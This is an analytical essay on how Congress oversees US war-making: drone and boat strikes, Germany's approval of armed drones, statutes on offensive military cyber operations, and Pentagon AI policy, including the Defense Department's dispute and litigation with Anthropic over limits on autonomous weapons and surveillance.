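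The administration has also taken two positions that are hard to reconcile. It told Congress that the United States is in an armed conflict with the cartels, which is how it justifies killing suspects instead of arresting them. It also says there are no hostilities, the term that triggers the War Powers Resolution's time limit. A government lawyer could correctly reply that "armed conflict" comes from international law and "hostilities" from domestic law, and that the terms serve different purposes. Even so, the government is claiming a wartime power to kill while avoiding the limit Congress set on how long it can fight without authorization.

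Presidents of both parties have also avoided the clock by treating each attack as a separate event that ends at once, a practice that FCNL (2026), a Quaker lobbying group, criticizes. That would be hard to do with the boat strikes, because by mid-July 2026 Isacson and Walsh had counted 63 attacks, all under one named operation, Southern Spear. They regard the strikes as murder under American law and argue that the Coast Guard already had a lawful way to stop such boats. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the strikes as aimed at "imminent threats against the United States," according to CBS News.

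Opponents of the boat strikes forced votes in Congress and narrowly lost them. In October 2025 the Senate rejected a resolution from Adam Schiff and Tim Kaine, 48 to 51. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, said he voted no because the text had no geographic limit and might have blocked strikes on Islamist groups in the Middle East. In December the House rejected a resolution on the strikes, 210 to 216, according to the Congressional Record. Two members of each party crossed party lines, according to CBS News' *House votes down latest war powers resolution to block Trump*. Both votes left the strikes neither approved nor prohibited, which in practice favored the president.

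The strikes have become less frequent but have not stopped. One on November 30, 2026, killed six people (Ceder 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). Another in early December brought the number of people killed since September 2025 to at least 248, according to CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026).

### Whether the 2001 law still stands

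The 2001 AUMF remains in force. In 2017 the House Appropriations Committee adopted an amendment to end it after 240 days, proposed by Barbara Lee, the only member of Congress who had voted against the 2001 law. House leaders removed the amendment before the spending bill reached the floor. That September the Senate voted 61 to 36 to set aside a similar proposal from Rand Paul.

Congress has had more success repealing authorizations that presidents no longer needed. After years of attempts, it repealed the 1991 and 2002 Iraq laws in the NDAA that Trump signed on December 18, 2025, according to Roll Call's *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals* (2025). Representatives Pramila Jayapal and Thomas Massie introduced a bill that month to repeal the 2001 law too. Bomboy's *Looking Back* (2026) reports that the bill had made no progress by September 2026 and cites a count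 of at least 22 countries where presidents have acted under the 2001 law.

Repeal would matter less now than it would have in 2010. It would remove the statutory basis for striking ISIS and al-Qaeda and for holding prisoners at Guantánamo. But Dickinson argues that the availability of drones would still help the executive branch claim that it needs no authorization. The boat strikes, which rest on no statute, support her argument. To return these decisions to Congress, a repeal would probably also need to define hostilities to include attacks that put no American in danger.

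### How Germany decided

The German government asked parliament about armed drones before it had any. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag, the lower house, must approve armed deployments abroad, and military contracts above 25 million euros go to the Bundestag's budget committee. Members therefore vote both on buying armed drones and on the missions abroad that would use them.

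The German parliament's defense committee held a public hearing on armed drones in 2014. In 2018 parliament approved leasing unarmed Israeli Heron TP drones, and the Social Democrats, then the junior partner in Angela Merkel's coalition, later blocked a plan to arm them (AFP's *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022)). The party changed its position when it led the next government, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine added urgency. On April 6, 2022, the budget committee approved the weapons, ending what Jennings (2022) describes as more than a decade of deliberation. The order was for 140 missiles costing 152 million euros, according to *Heron TP in Israel* (2022).

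The approval came with conditions. A draft of the committee's resolution allowed combat use only with parliament's explicit approval (Bloomberg's *German Coalition Agrees on $166 Million Budget to Arm Drones* (2022)). Operators had to be stationed in the region where the drones fly, and the government had to write binding rules for using the drones and get two committees to approve them, according to Overt Defense (2022). Thorsten Frei, a leader of the conservative opposition, welcomed the missiles but called the conditions a declaration of mistrust in the armed forces (Frei 2022, *Verteidigungspolitische Volte der SPD ist und bleibt unglaubwürdig*).

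Germany's process was only partly open, since the committee met behind closed doors and the details of the missiles are secret. Germany also had much less at stake than the United States, because it was not hunting terrorists around the world. Its consent rules had affected the American program years earlier. According to Whittle's 2014 book *Predator*, lawyers warned in 2001 that firing from a control station at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, would require the German government's permission, so engineers moved the crews to the United States and kept only a satellite relay in Germany.

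Germany's method was slow, and its soldiers bore some of the consequences. The US Air Force went from Jumper's order to a combat strike in sixteen months. German troops served in Afghanistan for nearly twenty years and came home in 2021, before the Bundestag had approved armed drones for them.

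## Offensive cyber operations: from a dispute over definitions to standing authority (2011 to 2026)

Congress never voted on whether to arm drones, but it has passed a law about military hacking in most years since 2011. It began legislating because officials could not agree on what kind of activity hacking was. By 2018 the armed forces had standing legal authority for secret attacks on foreign networks, and the members of Congress who wrote that authority were annoyed that the executive branch had taken so long to allow such attacks.

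### Three labels for one intrusion

The military's hackers work for US Cyber Command. The defense secretary ordered its creation in 2009, and its commanders have also run the NSA. To disable a computer abroad, the hackers must first break into it and stay there unnoticed. They often don't want the owner to learn who did it, even afterward.

An offensive cyber operation that hid its sponsor looked like covert action, which required a presidential finding and notice to the intelligence committees. Under a 1981 executive order, the CIA would also carry it out in peacetime unless the president chose another agency. None of these rules applied if the operation counted as a traditional military activity.

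Lawyers therefore argued over the word "traditional." Some asked whether hacking resembled anything armies had long done. Others relied on the 1991 compromise, which tied the exemption to current or anticipated hostilities. Chesney, in *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (2020), points out that the compromise was also hard to apply. Rival states hack each other constantly without fighting, so operations were often hard to connect to any hostilities the Pentagon was planning for.

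Cyber operations could also be labeled intelligence collection. Breaking into a network mainly to gather information is exempt from the covert action rules, but agencies must keep the intelligence committees informed of significant collection. In *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2023), Army lawyer Watford notes that one operator with one tool can collect intelligence, prepare an attack and carry it out within minutes or even seconds. The oversight system assumed that these were separate jobs, often done by separate agencies.

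Stuxnet, malicious code widely attributed to the United States, wrecked some of Iran's nuclear centrifuges before Congress had passed any law on offensive cyber operations.

### What each law permitted

In December 2011 Congress passed the NDAA for fiscal 2012. Section 954 affirmed that the Defense Department "upon direction by the President may conduct offensive operations in cyberspace." The department had to follow the same policies and law as for conventional weapons, including the law of armed conflict and the War Powers Resolution.

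The House and Senate negotiators explained in their report that the most effective response to a threat was sometimes an attack the government would not acknowledge. They evidently wanted such attacks to count as traditional military activity but left those words out of the statute, so the dispute continued. Chesney adds that the text left unclear whether the president had to approve each operation or could give one direction covering many. The negotiators also wrote that the War Powers Resolution "may apply." In *Congress Authorizes Offensive Military Action in Cyberspace*, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, called this wording odd because it implied that the resolution also might not apply.

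In November 2015 Congress passed a provision on military cyber operations, now codified at 10 U.S.C. 394, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. The original version required the secretary of defense to prepare for cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized to do so," conduct them in response to malicious activity by a foreign power. Congress did not specify who had to authorize them, so that still depended on the president's internal rules. President Obama had set those rules in a classified 2012 directive, which required several agencies to approve any significant operation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

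In their 2018 report on the NDAA for fiscal 2019, congressional negotiators complained that outside war zones the Pentagon could propose only operations it was prepared to conduct openly. They blamed the executive branch, which they said had "squandered years in interagency deliberations."

Section 1632 of that law settled the dispute by rewriting section 394 to say that a clandestine military operation in cyberspace "shall be considered a traditional military activity." Lawyers normally use "clandestine" for an operation that is meant to stay hidden and "covert" for one whose sponsor is meant to stay hidden. Congress defined "clandestine" here to include both. It also affirmed that the military could operate "short of hostilities," or in places where no hostilities were occurring, to prepare for later operations or deter an enemy.

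The president or the secretary of defense must authorize each clandestine operation or activity, and it must serve one of several listed purposes, such as defending against an attack. But the list also includes operations "directed by the President or the Secretary," so Chesney suspects that it adds nothing to the authorization requirement. He seems to be right, because any operation that either official authorizes is also one that the official has directed.

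Section 1642 of the same law looks more like an authorization for war, because it names enemies and the condition for acting against them. It applies when the National Command Authority (the president and the defense secretary or their alternates) determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting "an active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people. Attempts to influence elections count. Cyber Command may then take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks.

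The 2001 AUMF let presidents decide who the enemy was, so the list of four countries was an improvement. But it does not confine the president to those four, because Congress added that nothing in the section limits the secretary's authority to conduct other cyber operations. Chesney calls this a belt-and-suspenders provision. It removes doubt about operations against the four countries without implying that operations against anyone else need a statute.

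Congress soon went beyond the list. In December 2022 it let the president order operations against any foreign power waging such a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure. A year later it allowed the Pentagon to conduct "detection, monitoring, and other operations in cyberspace" against Mexican criminal organizations that smuggle drugs, people or weapons across the border. That law does not require a campaign of attacks, and its list of covered activities ends with "other illegal activities." Unlike Section 702, none of these authorities has an expiration date.

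### Notice within 48 hours, usually too late to matter

In return, Congress has required the secretary of defense since December 2017 to give written notice of any "sensitive military cyber operation" within 48 hours after it takes place. The notice goes to the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses.

Under section 395 of Title 10, a cyber operation is sensitive if the armed forces carry it out, it aims to achieve an effect against a terrorist organization or a country that the United States is not openly fighting, and it carries a medium or high risk on at least one of several measures. These measures include damage to bystanders, loss of intelligence, political retaliation and unwanted detection. The department does the scoring, so an operation that its planners rate as low risk on every measure needs no 48-hour notice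 unless the secretary chooses to treat it as sensitive.

Ali (2019), a Marine Corps lawyer, argues in *The Bloody Nose* that Section 395 does nothing for oversight of cyber operations that prepare the way for a conventional attack. The text gives his argument some support, because it covers only operations intended to achieve a cyber effect, and planting hidden access in an air defense network for use next year arguably has no effect yet.

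Congress receives less urgent information at fixed intervals. Since 2013, senior Pentagon officials have had to brief the defense committees every quarter. The U.S. Code's *Quarterly cyber operations briefings* requires them to cover all offensive operations and significant defensive ones, including clandestine activity. The Pentagon must also send the committees an annual report on its named operations and a quarterly summary of its legal reviews of cyber weapons.

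When Congress moved military hacking out of the covert action rules, it gave up the requirement for a written finding and, in most cases, advance notice of operations. The intelligence committees also lost automatic notice of each operation.

### The memorandum Congress could not read

The August 2018 law let the secretary of defense approve clandestine operations, but the president could still require him to consult other agencies first. The same month, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which replaced Obama's directive. The memorandum is classified, but according to press accounts, it allowed the Pentagon and Cyber Command to start some operations without White House approval.

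Cyber Command soon became more active. Around the 2018 midterm elections it disrupted the networks of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that had spread propaganda during the 2016 campaign, and sent messages to individual Russian hackers to show that it knew who they were. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Cyber Command attacked Iranian military systems while the White House was reportedly considering missile strikes.

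Members of Congress had helped clear the way for these operations, but they could not see the rules the military used to approve them. In February 2019, leaders of the House Armed Services Committee from both parties wrote to Trump to ask for a copy. Jim Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the subcommittee responsible for cyber operations, later publicly criticized the administration for failing to brief Congress, according to Nextgov's *Langevin presses Trump for details on cyber ops* (2019). Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump's cyberwarfare directive* (2019) reported, citing aides, that members wanted to know how agencies consulted one another before an attack.

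In July 2019 the House voted to force the White House to hand over all such memorandums. The amendment passed by voice vote in a package of uncontroversial changes to the defense bill (Roll Call's *House to Trump cough up cyberwarfare directive*, 2019). Early in 2020, more than a year after the memorandum took effect, the administration let members read it. Langevin then said he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place" (MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy*).

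Langevin's reaction suggests that the memorandum was less alarming than the secrecy around it. But the episode exposed a weakness in Section 394, which depends on operations being "appropriately authorized." For more than a year, the committees that wrote those words could not check what they meant in practice. Congress partly fixed this in the NDAA it passed in December 2019. The secretary must now notify the armed services committees within fifteen days of the president delegating authority over cyber operations to him, or of his approving a plan under that authority. The notice must list the countries where the military may act.

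In 2022 the Biden administration reviewed the memorandum, which PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* describes as unique in letting the military begin operations without White House approval. Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, urged President Biden to leave it unchanged because it let the Pentagon act quickly (WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022)). The Congressional Research Service's November 2024 primer listed no successor to the memorandum.

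### One server under each rule

Suppose hackers from a Russian intelligence agency spend months attacking American hospitals from a rented server in a third country. Cyber Command wants to wipe the server without revealing its role. The United States is not fighting in Russia or the third country.

| Rule | Who approves the operation | Who in Congress hears about it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action rules | The president, in a written finding | The intelligence committees, normally before it starts |
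| Section 954 (December 2011) | The president, perhaps once for many operations | The defense committees, at a quarterly briefing (from 2013) |
| Original section 394 (November 2015) | Whoever the president's own rules name; under Obama's directive, several agencies for a significant operation | The defense committees, at a quarterly briefing |
| Section 1632 (August 2018) | The president or the secretary of defense | The defense committees, within 48 hours afterward if it is sensitive, otherwise at a quarterly briefing |
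| Section 1642 (August 2018) | The National Command Authority, after determining that Russia is waging a campaign of attacks | The same as under Section 1632, plus quarterly reports on actions taken under the section |

If Cyber Command wiped the server on January 2, the quarterly briefing requirement alone would not make officials tell the committees until after the end of March. The 48-hour rule would probably apply too, since the data center's owner and the host country could both object, but the notice would still arrive after the server was wiped. The committees could then influence only the next operation, by complaining or cutting funds.

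Section 1642 does not require a new determination for each server, so one determination about Russia could support years of operations. The fifteen-day rule on delegated authority is the one most likely to give Congress any warning. If the secretary approved a plan in March for operations in May, the armed services committees would know the objectives and the countries in advance, but they would have no power to stop the operations.

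### Whether a cyberattack can be an act of war

Section 394 allows operations "short of hostilities," a word Congress left undefined in 1973. How much the section permits therefore depends on whether a cyberattack can amount to hostilities.

Chesney concludes that, under the executive branch's reasoning, a cyber operation by itself would not start the War Powers Resolution's sixty-day clock. The Office of Legal Counsel's test depends heavily on danger to American personnel, and a hacker at a base in Maryland faces none. Chesney thinks cutting off a large population's electricity for a long time could conceivably count as war, though he considers even that unclear under the office's approach. He also warns that the approach relies on an outdated picture of how the United States uses force.

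The Defense Department's general counsel went further in his 2020 speech. He said the president could order cyber operations for national defense "even if they amount to use of force."

Waxman agrees that most cyberattacks need no vote, but for a different reason. He thinks they are rarely, and perhaps never, exercises of war powers, because they don't directly risk American lives and, on the limited evidence so far, seldom provoke a violent response. He compares them to other uses of the armed forces short of combat. In 1941, for example, Attorney General Robert Jackson advised that the president could have American servicemen train British pilots in peacetime. Waxman thinks corrupting an adversary's military network can be more like training those pilots than like bombing the network.

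This argument is better for Congress than it first appears. Congress routinely regulates the training of foreign forces, covert action and international trade, whereas presidents often object to limits on their war powers as unconstitutional. Waxman points out that many cyberattacks run through commercial networks, and that the Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce.

Some scholars want Congress to approve any cyberattack above a certain level of damage. Waxman replies that a vote suits a decision with a clear starting point, such as a bombing campaign, but not daily contests inside many foreign networks at once. His objection is persuasive for the daily contests. It is much weaker for a decision to black out a foreign city, which would have a clear starting point and could kill people.

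Existing statutes do not treat that case differently. Chesney observes that no American law forbids planting malicious code in the control systems of a foreign power grid, and that nobody has made a significant proposal for one. The size of a cyber operation is also hard to control. Stuxnet accidentally spread around the world. NotPetya, a 2017 attack on Ukrainian companies that many governments attribute to Russia, disabled computers in countries that were not its target.

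### Engagement, mostly in one direction

Chesney calls this history "recurring and constructive congressional engagement." He contrasts it with the common view that Congress has abandoned its war powers, and notes that Congress wrote detailed rules for Cyber Command much faster than it had for CIA covert action. Waxman agrees and thinks the worry about presidents acting unilaterally is misplaced for military cyber operations. The Federation of American Scientists was more critical in 2011, describing Section 954 as a "blanket authorization" and the War Powers Resolution, one of the section's few limits, as a "weak reed."

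Chesney is right that Congress did far more here than it did for drones. It passed public laws that named the capability, the approving officials and, in one case, the adversaries. But it used most of that effort to remove obstacles. In April 2020 a bipartisan group of senators wrote to Cyber Command's commander asking him to consider further action against foreign hackers targeting pandemic research. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had similarly pushed for more plutonium. Members who disliked Section 1642 could oppose it at final passage only by voting against the whole defense bill.

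It's also unclear how well the reporting works. Chesney wrote in 2020 that finding out would take extensive interviews with the people who handle the notices. Waxman wanted the reports to deal more with results, including damage to bystanders. Congress moved in that direction in January 2021, when it rewrote the definition of a sensitive operation to include operations that turn out to cause medium or high collateral effects.

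Watford proposes instead that the armed services committees also take over oversight of intelligence collection by military units, so that one set of members would see a whole cyber operation. That would end the arguments over labels, but it would leave oversight to committees that have mostly pressed the military to do more.

### Private companies as attackers

In 2026 the question shifted to who may conduct offensive cyber operations. On March 6 the White House released a seven-page cyber strategy. Fattahi (2026), in *Trump's Cyber Strategy*, describes it as a decisive turn toward offensive operations, made while the government was cutting back the civilian agency that helps defend American networks. In September officials previewed a Pentagon strategy that emphasized offensive operations, AI and closer ties to industry (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next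 week, sources say*).

The Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA had already included a pilot program that would let contractors conduct access operations (breaking into networks) under Cyber Command, according to *Senate FY27 NDAA Opens Door to Contractor Cyber Operations* (Isenberg, 2026). Section 395 covers operations that the armed forces carry out, so Congress would need to make clear that the 48-hour notice applies to contractors too. The pilot is stalled along with the rest of the bill.

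Without waiting for a statute, President Trump signed a memorandum on August 12 that lets vetted American companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups online (White House, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*, 2026). Two program directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or that would amount to a use of force under international law. The agencies can require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which the company would forfeit if it broke its contract.

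If a criminal gang had rented the server in the earlier example, a company could now wipe it under this program. The Pentagon's notice rules would not apply, because the armed forces would not be involved. The published text of the memorandum requires no report to Congress.

Officials must also assume that a foreign group is not part of a government unless there is "clear intelligence" that it is. Hackers who work for Russian intelligence often look like ordinary criminals, so this assumption makes it easier for a company to attack a foreign state by mistake.

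The administration has framed the program to fit an exemption in the federal hacking statute of 1986. The statute makes it a crime to break into computers but exempts lawfully authorized "investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" by law enforcement agencies. The memorandum describes the companies' work in nearly the same words. Congress wrote the exemption for the government's own agents, and extending it to contractors who destroy data abroad is a considerable stretch, though close government control makes it more defensible.

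The old argument over covert action could also return, because Section 1632 settled it only for the military. The Justice Department would have to rely on a separate exception for traditional law enforcement activities, and it would face the Pentagon's old question of how a new kind of operation can count as traditional.

The law firm Wiley, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), stresses that the program does not allow "hacking back," in which victims retaliate on their own. It says the program resembles the approval process in the 2018 memorandum. It also advises companies to find out in advance whether the government will protect them from lawsuits, since past cooperation on surveillance led to litigation. If companies refuse to join without immunity, the administration will need a statute after all, as was needed for the telephone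 companies in 2008.

Jason Kitka, a former Cyber Command official, called the memorandum "a perpetual motion machine for billable threats," CyberScoop reported, because companies could profit from finding new targets. Josh Steinman, a senior White House cyber official in Trump's first term, welcomed it. The program's directors must finish their first status report by February 8, 2027, and deliver it to two White House officials.

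## Military AI under department policy, and Congress's first limits (2012 to 2026)

Congress legislated on military hacking but passed little law on autonomous weapons, which it left to the Defense Department for more than a decade. The department wrote its own rules for them in November 2012, and in late 2026 those rules still largely take the place of a statute. Congress began asking for briefings about them in December 2023. In early 2026, a dispute over one software contract became the main public argument about how the military may use AI, because the contract dealt with questions that no law answered.

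### A directive the secretary can rewrite

Directive 3000.09, which the department revised in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as a missile that steers itself to a target a person has chosen. It does not cover cyber tools, unarmed aircraft or software that only advises a commander.

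The directive bans none of these weapons. Its central rule is that they must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), citing Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate without manual control. A commander who sends a drone to hunt for tanks in a stretch of desert may therefore have used enough judgment, even though nobody approves the individual shots.

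The department has never clearly defined "appropriate," and it has a decent reason. A gun that protects a ship from missiles has to fire within seconds, while a drone looking for one man in a city usually leaves time for a person to check. A single standard would be too strict for the gun or too loose for the drone. But without a clear definition, people outside the department, including members of Congress, can hardly tell whether a commander has broken the rule.

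An autonomous weapon normally has to pass two reviews. Before formal development begins, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it. Before the military uses it in operations, the vice chairman and the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment must approve it again. Some weapons are exempt from both reviews, including operator-supervised guns that defend ships. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews for an "urgent military need."

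Everyone in this process works for the secretary of defense, who can amend or cancel the directive without a vote or advance notice to Congress. The NDAA for fiscal 2024 requires only that the department brief the defense committees within thirty days of a change. President Kennedy's order to put locks on nuclear weapons had the same weakness.

### What Congress enacted in December 2025

The NDAA for fiscal 2026 contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, many of them meant to speed its adoption. Section 1061, the one on autonomous weapons, requires the department to notify the defense committees in writing within thirty days after it waives the directive. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected duration. It must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. That makes it more useful than the notices about cyber operations, because members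 outside the committees could in principle read it.

The law still requires only a notice, which could arrive after the weapon is already in use. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the department need not tell the committees if a waiver runs past its expected end. A separate law from the year before requires annual reports on autonomous weapons through 2029, but those reports might not cover waivers from earlier years.

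Section 1535 requires a steering committee under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman to prepare for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most kinds of mental work). By January 31, 2027, the committee must send Congress a forecast of the technology, an assessment of what adversaries are doing with it, and a strategy that includes guardrails to keep people making the decisions.

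Congress gave the committee a large assignment but no staff or money of its own. It required the committee to meet only once every three months, so it may meet three or four times before its report is due. The committee was supposed to exist by April 1, 2026, but there was no public sign of it by the end of June. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had written to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing on it. The law dissolves the committee at the end of 2027.

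Section 1533 requires a team of technology officials to write a standard method for assessing the department's AI models, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. Congress set no minimum scores. It gave the team until June 2027 to finish the method and the department until January 2028 to assess its major systems, while AI companies release new frontier models many times a year.

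The definition of a major system is a bigger problem than the deadlines, because it relies on a user count, which is easy to administer but a poor measure of danger. It covers only systems with at least 500 users a year in the department, and it excludes any that are solely for research or testing. A targeting tool with forty users would not need an assessment by 2028, even if those forty people chose every target in a war.

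Section 1513 also requires the department to write security standards for AI contractors, to guard against threats such as sabotaged training data. The department must weigh the security benefits against how much the standards would slow development. None of these four sections sets rules for how the military may use AI. The same law bans some foreign AI products, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, so Congress restricted where the department's AI comes from before it restricted any use.

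### Orders to move faster

On January 9, 2026, three weeks after the NDAA became law, Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the department. It stated that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Alignment is the degree to which a model behaves as its makers and users intend. As in other arms races, the reasoning is that a military that waits for a flawless system may face an opponent that didn't wait. But the law had just directed the department to weigh speed against security, and the strategy gave Congress reason to doubt that the department would do so seriously.

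One part of the strategy had immediate legal effect. Under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism," Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The clause meant that companies selling AI to the military could no longer forbid particular uses that the law allowed.

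President Trump issued his own directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on June 5. It gave Hegseth and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models "from multiple vendors." It also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year. One stated aim was to adopt systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities."

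Both phrases look like responses to the dispute with Anthropic, which had been in court for three months by then. A department with several suppliers depends less on any one supplier's terms. The memorandum also shows how little protection a directive gives. The president could order the main American rule on autonomous weapons rewritten in three months, while the assessment team that Congress had created the previous December still had a year left.

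### Two refusals

Anthropic is an American AI company whose main product is Claude, a general-purpose model. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The department had cleared it for classified work after eighteen months of vetting. The contract allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

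Anthropic relied on the department to follow these prohibitions. It could not see what officials typed into the model, and it could not alter or switch off a version it had already delivered.

In the fall of 2025 the department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

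Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a separate reason for each refusal. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could be grave. Suppliers often make this kind of claim about their products. On surveillance, he wrote that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible" in ways the law was not written to address. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, for example, a model could sift all the data about Americans that agencies buy from brokers without a court order.

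The department objected to a supplier making these decisions at all. Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and told him that his concerns were "understandable," but that the department had other vendors who would never hold a veto over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. If so, officers might have had to wait for the company's approval during an operation.

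Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that the questions raised concerns that the company might disable its software. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that Michael had misunderstood, and Amodei told the department that he did not object to that use.

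The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in the two uses Anthropic prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement," according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. By that account, Anthropic's terms would have barred little that the department wanted to do. The department's stronger argument for refusing them is about precedent, since accepting two conditions from one supplier could lead the next to ask for more.

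Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the department in court, argued the department's case well. Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a vendor creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a critical product. There is also a democratic argument, since voters elect the president and Congress but did not elect Amodei.

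That argument would be much stronger if elected officials had set limits for the department. On autonomous weapons, "lawful" meant little more than complying with the general law of war and Directive 3000.09. The directive allows a weapon to fire without anyone approving the shot, and Hegseth could change it. The surveillance laws are more detailed, but they leave the gap for purchased data. Anthropic had only its contract to rely on, whereas Qwest had FISA when it refused to help the NSA in 2001.

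A contract was also a weak safeguard, because it bound the department only as long as the department wanted that supplier. On February 27, within hours of the break with Anthropic, Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the protections in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater." Whether or not he was right, the public had no vote on the terms of either agreement.

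### From an ultimatum to a ban

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

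Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He said the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions," but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though departments that relied on it would have up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

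Afterward, Michael wrote a four-page memo on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Congress learned of all this by letter. One of the laws Hegseth used requires the secretary to conclude that no less intrusive measure would work, notify certain committees, and explain his reasons. Hegseth did not say in his letters which less intrusive measures he had considered. By April, the Congressional Research Service had published a briefing for members on the dispute, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

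### Two procurement laws, two results

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the department had relied on two statutes. Congress wrote both to keep spies and saboteurs out of government computer systems. The first, from a 2010 defense bill, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the actions of any person and includes the vaguer verb "manipulate."

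Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the case under the older law. She blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

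The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California was especially skeptical of the claim of danger. Michael first said that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later, after it became clear that Anthropic had no such access, the government argued instead that the company might corrupt a future version. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody can inspect. According to news reports in the record, the NSA, part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model in April. Lin stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

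Anthropic lost one claim that bears on Congress's powers. It argued, citing *Youngstown*, that no statute or constitutional power allowed the president to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that Anthropic's passing references to procurement laws and the power of the purse did not show that the president had clearly exceeded his authority.

The newer law sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On April 8, during the war with Iran, that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military gets vital technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 the court ruled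 for the department, two to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the 2018 definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so the company's good motives did not matter. He had a good reply to the argument that Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivery. The department needs new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one in training, so the department would keep depending on the company's choices. He also concluded that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on AI regulation. Lin had found the opposite about motive. The two courts do not conflict on the meaning of the statutes, because the majority had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower 2010 definition.

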